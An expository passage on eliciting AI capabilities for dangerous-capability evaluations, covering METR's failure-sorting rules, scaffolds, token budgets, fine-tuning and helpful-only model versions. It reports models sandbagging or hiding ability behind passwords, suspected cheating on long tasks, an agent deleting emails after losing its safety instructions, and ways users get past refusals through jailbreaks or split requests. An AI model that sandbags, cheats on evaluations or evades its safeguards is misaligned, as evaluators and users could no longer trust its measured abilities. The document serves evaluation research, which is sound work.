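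The account has trouble with safety training that works perfectly. If training ensured that no prompt could ever make a model try to produce hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and mention a possible amendment requiring that some suitable action be available to the model in practice. Evaluators will rarely face training this effective. They can seldom show that nothing would make a model try, so it is safer for them to assume that somebody will find a way around a refusal.

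*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) instead defines ability by success rate alone, using the probability that a model solves a given task within a computing budget. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and within the model's ability if it exceeds a chosen threshold. In between, success varies a lot from one attempt to the next. The threshold usefully separates a reliable ability from a lucky guess. But a model that always refuses a task has the same success rate as one that doesn't know how to do it, so an evaluator has to read the runs to tell them apart.

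### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures can change a score a great deal but have little to do with underlying ability. A small, general change would fix them, such as a bug fix, minor scaffold work or a small amount of training data.

Many spurious failures come from habits that suit a chatbot. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly claim that it cannot use the internet, wait for a human to approve its plan, or do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it. It may also lack a general fact such as today's date, which one line in the prompt would supply. METR always counts bugs as spurious, including bugs in the task itself. For example, a scoring program may reject a correct answer, or an online service may block the agent because it behaves like a bot.

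METR distinguishes a bad habit from a lack of ability by asking whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could notice and correct the mistake, and whether GPT-4 could learn to recognise it. To count as a bad habit, the mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, an evaluator can correct for an agent that always underestimates how many tokens an approach will use. If the agent's estimates are too low for some approaches and too high for others, it has poor judgement, which METR treats as a real failure.

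Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, forget its goal, or fail to use information from earlier in the run. METR also includes failures that a much better scaffold might prevent, if building it would take a lot of work, so the name is slightly misleading. In those cases the model might have the ability, but the evaluator can't easily find out.

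A tradeoff failure is easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may do harm on others. Suppose an agent checks every step so carefully that it uses up its tokens before it finishes. Telling it to work faster would help on that task but cause careless mistakes elsewhere. METR also includes some failures that look like bugs, such as a browsing tool that cannot display one particular website, because writing special code for every such website would tailor the agent to the test.

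### From the practice tasks to the final score

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means at least fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and giving it a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, execute commands and handle tasks too long for it to read all at once. The agent should not do noticeably worse than earlier models on these basics. If several versions of the model or the scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

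The evaluator next runs the agent on the development set, the tasks reserved for practice. It finds the most important causes of failure, deals with them, runs the agent again and repeats. It has to fix or patch every spurious failure. It should also make a good-faith attempt to remove the real ones, by training the model or improving the scaffold. For tradeoffs, it can look for a reasonable general fix or patch that type of failure by hand on both sets of tasks. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, from outside METR, also recommends reading transcripts to see how common spurious failures are, and then fixing them.

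METR allows an evaluator to stop when no spurious failures remain on the development set, provided the evaluator has either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five main causes and new types keep appearing in their place. Without a rule like this, an evaluator could keep finding new failures until the budget ran out.

The evaluator then runs the test set. For each spurious failure, it can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. It does the same for any type of failure it decided to patch during practice. All other failures count against the model, even if the evaluator can now see how to fix them.

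### Ten failed runs

In this invented example, an agent attempts 20 tasks once each and succeeds at ten, so its success rate is 50% before the evaluator sorts the failures. The table lists the ten failed runs. The evaluator tried to reduce both types of tradeoff failure during practice and now counts any that remain as failures.

| Run | What went wrong | Type | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
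| 1 | The model refuses to write a practice phishing email | Spurious | Succeeds on a rerun |
| 2 | The scaffold cuts off the instructions | Spurious | Succeeds on a rerun |
| 3 | The scoring program rejects a correct answer | Spurious | Counts as a success |
| 4 | The agent stops halfway and leaves the rest to the user | Spurious | Continues, then misunderstands an encryption method |
| 5 | The virtual machine crashes | Spurious | Reruns, then forgets its goal |
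| 6 | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Tradeoff | Stands |
| 7 | The browsing tool cannot display one website | Tradeoff | Stands |
| 8 | The agent misunderstands a statistical concept | Real | Stands |
| 9 | The agent forgets a requirement from earlier in the run | Real | Stands |
| 10 | The agent lacks knowledge of a specialised field | Real | Stands |

Repairing the five spurious failures produces three more successes, bringing the total to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Runs 4 and 5 still fail, because removing the spurious failure exposed a real one. If the evaluator saved time by counting all five as successes, the score would be 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it had also decided during practice to treat the two tradeoffs as spurious, and counted them as successes, the score would be 17 out of 20, or 85%. METR permits all of these choices, so an evaluator could report a score from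 65% to 85% for the same ten failures.

Results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggest that repairing a run is considerably more accurate than crediting it. METR asked trained annotators to find the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Bad reasoning was the most common mistake, with 43 cases, followed by bad plans and submitting an answer too early.

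METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. A weaker model, GPT-4-Turbo, recognised this mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it, so the mistake seemed easy to fix. METR rewound each run to the point of the mistake, had the agent generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first that avoided the mistake. It did this again whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating nearly the same action until they ran out of tokens.

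If METR had counted those ten runs as successes, it would have recorded six too many. The sample was small and METR chose runs that were easy to patch, so the success rate for spurious failures in general could be quite different. But the experiment shows that fixing the most visible mistake is often not enough to complete a task.

### Warning signs, outside review and attestation

After sorting the failures, the evaluator looks for signs that the score is still misleading. One sign is wide variation between runs of the same task. If the agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs, the instructions may have more than one reasonable interpretation, the scaffold may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Another sign is a much higher score on one task than on others of similar difficulty.

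Other warning signs concern the whole evaluation. Occasional successes on extremely hard tasks may be lucky guesses. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR recommends testing a less closely fitted agent to see whether it does better. The evaluator should also apply the whole procedure to a well-known model such as GPT-4 and check that the score is about as expected. A harder check is whether the evaluator can recover the hidden ability of a password-locked model, which hides its ability until it receives a password.

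METR wants somebody other than the evaluator to be able to review how the failures were sorted. The reviewer reads the transcripts of the test runs, checks that each failed run has a summary of what happened and why, and looks for a legitimate reason to count the failure against the model. For instance, that type of failure may never have appeared on the development set, or the evaluator may have tried and failed to fix it there. In the invented example, a reviewer would accept run 6 as a failure only after asking what the evaluator had done about agents that run out of tokens.

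This review only works if the reviewer gets the right parts of the transcript. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to judge models' abilities from their transcripts on tests that had become so easy that scores no longer distinguished the models. In some fields, the models' reasoning and tool use were informative about their ability, but their messages were not. A developer that shares the messages but not the reasoning may therefore be withholding the most informative part.

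Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains every run with a less than perfect score and addresses the warning signs. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and so do not expect another team to do much better on the test set. They declare too that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR does not ask them to declare that no such improvement exists, because another team that tried a hundred ideas might well find one. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat the score, and the evaluators would compare their projection with what agents built on the model actually achieve.

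### The evaluations of o1-preview and o1

In 2024 METR evaluated o1-preview, one of the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, and the smaller o1-mini. METR found that neither exceeded the best public model it had tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned and planned well, their scores had risen substantially after a little work on the scaffold, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

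METR had reportedly worked with the models for about ten days. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, a small team experienced in such evaluations should be able to complete the recommended elicitation within about a month. METR therefore had roughly a third of that time, and its scaffold did not yet suit this new kind of model.

METR's later evaluation of the full o1 used an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. Commentators discussing the o1 results said that about 70% of the failures were spurious, and some concluded that removing even part of them would make the agent far more capable. A member of METR's team replied that METR applied the label broadly, and that in experiments with earlier models, a small effort had fixed only about half of the problems METR called spurious. If the same was true here, modest work would have removed roughly a third of all the failures, which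 is enough to make the measured score a poor guide to what the model could do.

After o1-preview's release, other people's scaffolds substantially improved its performance on coding tasks, which supports METR's caution. Both models are long out of date, but the problem would recur with any model that behaves differently from its predecessors. Evaluators can only learn how to get the best out of such a model by working with it, and their access may end before they have finished.

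### How much the sorting can bear

METR published these rules before using them in a full evaluation. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups or that they respond to fixes as expected. Later evidence is mixed. Four of ten patched runs succeeded, and the estimate is that about half of spurious failures are easy to fix. Both figures suggest that some failures are as superficial as they look, but that many of those METR labels spurious are not.

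The sorting also leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous ability could call a refusal a real limitation, or remove some successful runs because of a supposed bug. METR's main safeguard is that evaluators may not lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score drops significantly after they remove or redo runs, METR treats the drop as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation.

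METR also makes it harder to dismiss a success than to excuse a failure. To exclude a task because the model has memorised the solution, the evaluator needs specific evidence beyond an unusually high score, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task. An evaluator that suspects a fault made the task too easy may change the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug, or if people attempting the task again find it significantly easier than the original baseliners did.

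These safeguards raise the score. That is reasonable when the evaluator wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed threat. But the resulting scores are a bad way to rank models unless every evaluator handles failures the same way.

METR acknowledges that the score can still be too low, because some weaknesses never show up as a specific mistake that an evaluator could label. For instance, a badly worded prompt might make an agent slightly worse at everything, and a reviewer who read every transcript would see only ordinary real failures. METR also warns that finding and correcting failures on the test set may take a lot of work, which grows as tasks get longer.

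Decisions about individual runs matter even more for today's strongest agents, which fail few of the tasks in METR's suite. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that in 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted runs with suspected cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

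## Scaffolds, tools and computing budgets

Evaluators can measure how much another scaffold or a larger budget would help an agent by changing one of them and rerunning the same tasks. They cannot learn this from sorting failed runs. In such experiments since 2024, some researchers found no measurable difference between scaffolds, while others raised an agent's success rate from almost nothing to more than half.

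### One step in a simple scaffold

ReAct is a simple scaffold that repeats the basic cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result. METR uses it for many of its time-horizon measurements. Suppose an agent has to repair a web server that will not start. The model writes that another program may be using the server's network port, then gives a command that lists the programs using each port. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the transcript, so the model can see which program is using the server's port and stop it in the next step.

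This loop is easy to build badly. A command may print a million lines or never finish, so the scaffold has to truncate long outputs and stop commands that run too long. In 2024, METR tested a publicly available version of ReAct that performed very poorly until METR added both safeguards. Even then, it did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model.

Scaffolds also differ in the tools and instructions they provide. Codex runs much the same loop as ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, lets the main agent start helpers that search the code or plan the next steps. Both provide much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

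### Advisers, raters and summaries

Triframe, which METR originally developed for o1-preview, adds deliberation before every action. One copy of the model writes advice on strategy, and several others each propose an action. In the server example, one might propose stopping the program using the port, and another moving the server to a different port. More copies then compare and rate the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one.

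Generating several candidate actions and choosing the best should help if a model is better at recognising a good action than at producing one on the first try. METR's most sophisticated agent in 2024 generated eight candidates at every step and chose the one rated highest by a reward model, a second model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The agent needed about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the reward model also had to process all the text.

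In a long run, the transcript eventually outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. With compaction, the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary that the model writes. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the scaffold compact the transcript whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

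Summarising an agent's context lets it keep working, but the summary may leave out something it needs. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails after its safety instructions were lost in this way.

### What tokens, retries and time limits restrict

In a long run, reading takes up most of the token budget, because the scaffold sends the transcript again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the evaluator counts the whole transcript every time, as METR did in 2024 when it plotted success against tokens. Then $n$ steps use

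$$1{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. A hundred steps use about 5 million, although the final transcript is only 100,000 tokens long. Two hundred steps use about 20 million. Doubling the budget therefore pays for only about 40% more steps, unless compaction keeps the transcript short.

A retry limit caps the number of times the agent may submit an answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run, but ended the run early if another model judged several submissions in a row to be equivalent. They gave credit if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, retries added 25 percentage points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not.

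Whether an evaluator should give that feedback depends on the real task. Someone trying stolen passwords learns at once whether one works, but a patient who asks for medical advice does not learn at once whether the advice is right. When there is no feedback, crediting a run for any correct submission is generous, since the user would still have to pick out the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

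An evaluator can also split the same token budget across several short runs instead of one long one. This worked best on sets of questions that needed no tools, and least well when the agent had to build up its work in one environment, where each new run starts from nothing.

Wall-clock limits restrict elapsed time, which includes waiting for slow tools and for the developer's servers. A cap on turns restricts the number of exchanges between model and scaffold, so an agent that does a little in each turn runs out of turns earlier in the task than one that does a lot. Either limit can make success rates level off where more tokens would still have helped. McFadyen and colleagues imposed a 90-minute limit on each call to the model and reran every run that reached it.

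### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024 METR tried to estimate how much a modest elicitation effort could add to a model's measured ability. It chose 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult science questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. The GPT-4 base model, which had learned only to predict text, succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, in which OpenAI trained the model further to follow instructions, and it succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold.

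METR then changed the scaffold by adopting OpenAI's format for calling tools, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally introducing the reward model. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant because both figures had a margin of ±6 percentage points.

OpenAI's post-training improved the agent about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that the basic fine-tuning in its guidelines is important and, more tentatively, that dramatic further gains are hard to get once someone has done this competently.

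That second conclusion rests on a limited search. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. The 5% may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Some tasks were included because an earlier agent had occasionally succeeded at them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength.

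Performance had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so the budget probably did not limit these agents. Later models can use far more tokens. By February 2026, METR was allowing 16 million per task for GPT-5, 32 times as many.

### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

METR's critics suspect that it underestimates models by testing them in general scaffolds instead of the products that developers have tuned to their own models. In February 2026 METR checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

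Judging from the transcripts, the commercial scaffolds may have had no advantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit the Codex scaffold better, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

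Scaffolds made a much larger difference in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds: ReAct; one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 percentage points.

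The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs that hit a software fault on Anthropic's side, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser where the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount, so much of the gap may come from the tools. But a scaffold's structure can also matter. With identical tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater.

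Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held on the easier questions, where the gaps for Anthropic's small, medium and large models were 25, 13 and 3 points. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so evaluators cannot assume that this dependence will disappear as models improve.

The largest effect comes from ClawsBench, the test by Li and colleagues. Agents handled office work in imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services. Six models in a scaffold called OpenClaw succeeded 0–8% of the time when they had no instructions for operating the services. They made up commands, and many runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues then added short manuals that the agent could open when needed, and ten general rules based on earlier failures. Success rates rose to 39–63%.

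Codex and Claude Code, the developers' own scaffolds, had an advantage over OpenClaw only when the agents lacked the manuals and rules. Without them, GPT-5.4 succeeded 30% of the time in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw, because Codex already describes its tools to the model. When the agents had the manuals and rules, success rates in the developers' scaffolds and OpenClaw differed by at most 6 percentage points.

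### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues supplied information without which their tasks were nearly impossible, whereas METR in 2026 compared scaffolds that already had working tools and adequate instructions. Large gains seem to come from removing an obstacle, and after that a more elaborate loop adds much less. In ClawsBench, either the manuals or the rules alone brought two of the more capable models to roughly 55–60%, and adding the other made little difference.

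Whether an obstacle exists depends on the task and the model. Compaction does nothing for a run that fits in the context window, but in a long network attack it can preserve a password that the agent found hours earlier. This may be why OpenAI found that compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on simulated network attacks. Starace turned off the reasoning that the models usually do before answering, so a scaffold with its own planning stage may have replaced some of it.

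Li and colleagues also refined their rules and manuals on the same tasks they used for scoring. They call the gains an upper bound on what would transfer to new tasks.

The units also differ. In the earlier example, the agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. If a better scaffold raised its success rate on tasks of one length from 50% to 58%, its time horizon would grow by about 45%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but METR's comparison, which used one pair of scaffolds for each of two models, could have missed it.

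### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets larger than evaluators normally allow. The table gives the average gain in points.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
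| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets raised scores on the two programming benchmarks only a little, partly because the usual budgets for these benchmarks are already large. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where a budget about 600 times larger had almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

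Newer models generally got further with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress from one generation to the next. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that the tokens a model needs increase with the time a human expert would take. A cap will therefore cause the most failures on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's time horizon.

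In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is good enough if it hardly changes with spending. If more spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to account for spending.

### An attack in 32 steps

AISI's clearest evidence about budgets comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for practising attacks. It imitates a company network with four subnetworks and roughly 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attack is divided into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The agent starts without any login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

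In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's two cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, GPT-5.5 had also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

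Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the end of the attack.

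The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company because it has no active security staff or defensive software, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI cannot say how the model would do against strong defences. Testing with a larger token budget would not resolve this, because an agent facing active defenders might lose access long before it had used 100 million tokens.

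### Fixed and tailored scaffolds

When AISI measures time horizons for hacking tasks, it uses a simple scaffold and a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Without the token cap, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and every time on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

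The cap makes it possible to compare models across several years, but when it is tight, the score depends partly on how efficiently a model works. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks on every attempt despite the cap, so it will not keep the test useful for long.

A tailored scaffold comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, but it prevents a fair comparison between models. OpenAI also considers it impractical for now to build one for every model and task.

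METR compromises by choosing from a small set of general scaffolds. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using one scaffold for both would have put one at a disadvantage. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, so that the test includes a setup that customers use. It also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies, which is more questionable because OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models.

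Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the main result depends on the choice of scaffold. This takes little work compared with building a tailored scaffold for every model. The evaluator has some reason to trust a result that barely changes. If the score changes by 20 points, however, a ranking based on one scaffold means little, and the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do.

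For computing budgets, McFadyen and colleagues advise reporting performance over a wide range of token counts and comparing models at equal counts. The same runs can then support a fair comparison and show each model's best performance.

### AISI's checklist and the choice of attacker

The effort to put into elicitation also depends on whose behaviour the evaluator wants to predict. In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist that AISI's teams use for this work. It covers three areas:

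- For sound experiments, researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will run, and carry out a pilot study. They also keep test material from leaking into the practice tasks.
- For sharing knowledge, they report results in a common format, including techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them.
- For the elicitation itself, they find and fix egregious failures, check that the agent has suitable tools and uses them properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

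AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as provisional, because a technique that works for one model or task often fails on another. A researcher could follow the whole checklist and still miss a prompt or tool that would have improved the model's performance, but the checklist makes it easier for a colleague to see what the researcher tried.

AISI also relates elicitation to different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and available computing power. Attackers need subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers. To estimate how much a model helps a beginner, an evaluator might use an ordinary chat window and a small computing budget. For an organised criminal group, the evaluator might build a custom scaffold, have a specialist write the prompts and allow 100 million tokens per attempt.

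Evaluators should在match their elicitation effort to what the attacker could manage, so that they don't attribute the success of an expensive setup to a beginner. But estimates for beginners can quickly go out of date. If a skilled group publishes its scaffold, a beginner can use it without understanding how it works.

### Pricing an enhancement in training compute

Evaluators may want to measure how much they have improved an agent, but percentage-point gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the increase in training computation that would have improved the model as much as the enhancement did.

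Suppose developers train a model efficiently with an amount of computation $C$, and it scores 40% on a benchmark. With a new scaffold it scores 55%. The next step is to estimate $C'$, the computation needed to train a similar model that scores 55% without the scaffold. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If $C'$ is five times $C$, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, so they could often establish only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain from the tools was more than 20-fold. The table shows this and four other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the original training cost, and the running cost is a multiple of the cost without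 the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
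| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but far more can afford to run one task with an enhancement at 80 times the usual price. An enhancement's gain gives a rough forecast of what later models could do. If a scaffold has a gain of 10, a later model with ten times the training computation might do as well without it. AISI likewise sees strong elicitation as a possible way to anticipate what future models will do.

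Each figure applies only to its own benchmark, as the last row shows. More training usually helps on a much wider range of tasks than a calculator does, so a gain of 20 from a calculator does not make a model as capable in general as one trained with 20 times the computation. The estimates also come from models from 2023 or earlier, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how the gains would change with larger models.

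The calculation may have no answer for agents. A model without a scaffold can describe how to repair a server, but it cannot run any commands, however much computation went into its training. An evaluator can still compare a good scaffold with a basic one, but the measured gain then depends on how good the basic one is.

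## Fine-tuning and model versions without refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, whereas a better scaffold or a larger budget leaves them unchanged. Evaluators can use fine-tuning to reach abilities that their prompts have not brought out, and so can anyone who steals or downloads the weights.

### Why prompts can miss an ability

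How well a model answers can depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who saw only those answers would have underestimated the models.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

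There may always be a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried. Fine-tuning reduces the need to search for it, because the evaluator trains the model to do the task well however the request is worded.

### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it never had. Suppose fine-tuning on five worked examples raises a model's success rate on new programming problems from 20% to 70%. The model could probably program already, since five examples are too few to teach programming. If the same improvement takes 50,000 examples, the model may have learned a good deal of programming from them. With several hundred examples, it would be hard to tell how much of the ability was new.

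Counting training examples isn't always enough, because a single one can contain everything the model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one successful game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then succeeded nearly every time. But the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves it had seen. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether the test tasks require anything the training examples did not contain.

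Someone who steals a model usually needs less data and computing power to bring out an ability it already has than to teach it a new one. A few examples may be enough to bring out an existing ability. This distinction also matters to an evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming on purpose, because improvement after training is evidence of this only if the model had the ability before training.

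### Demonstrations and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each demonstrated answer more likely given its task. The evaluator usually trains the model on the demonstrations several times and then tests it on tasks that weren't among them.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task several times, a scoring program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned higher grades. The process starts again with the slightly improved model.

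This only works if some attempts are better than others. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but for a model that succeeds on 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. In the second case, nearly every group of 16 attempts contains only failures, and the model learns nothing from a group if all the attempts in it get the same grade.

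Supervised fine-tuning can take little computing power, but someone has to produce good demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for open-ended work such as research. Demonstrations written by another model may also disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to reason. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, but it requires a reliable way to grade answers, and it takes far more computing power because the model has to generate all the attempts.

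For either method, the evaluator needs the model's weights or a developer's API that allows fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes permission to fine-tune as part of the deepest level of access a developer can give.

### Versions without refusals or safeguards

Developers often have a version of a model, usually called "helpful-only", that complies with harmful requests. They can give evaluators access to it and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Evaluators then don't need to fine-tune the model to get past refusals.

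Refusals can make a large difference to a score. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested it on long questions about biological threats. The version with safety training scored about 0% because it refused to answer, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). After further training, the model scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%. On the hacking tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

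A score from the public version can understate what someone who stole the model could get from it, since they could train the refusals away. An employee might not need to retrain the model if the company keeps a helpful-only version on its servers. Ordinary users can sometimes partly get around the refusals by using jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to estimate the most that such users could get from o3.

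Tests of a version without refusals can still underestimate a model's capabilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against open refusals might leave a model that complies but quietly does worse than it could. Someone who stole the model might also train it further in a dangerous field, which the developer may not have done for the version without refusals. Charnock and colleagues note that a dishonest evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack.

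### Password-locked models

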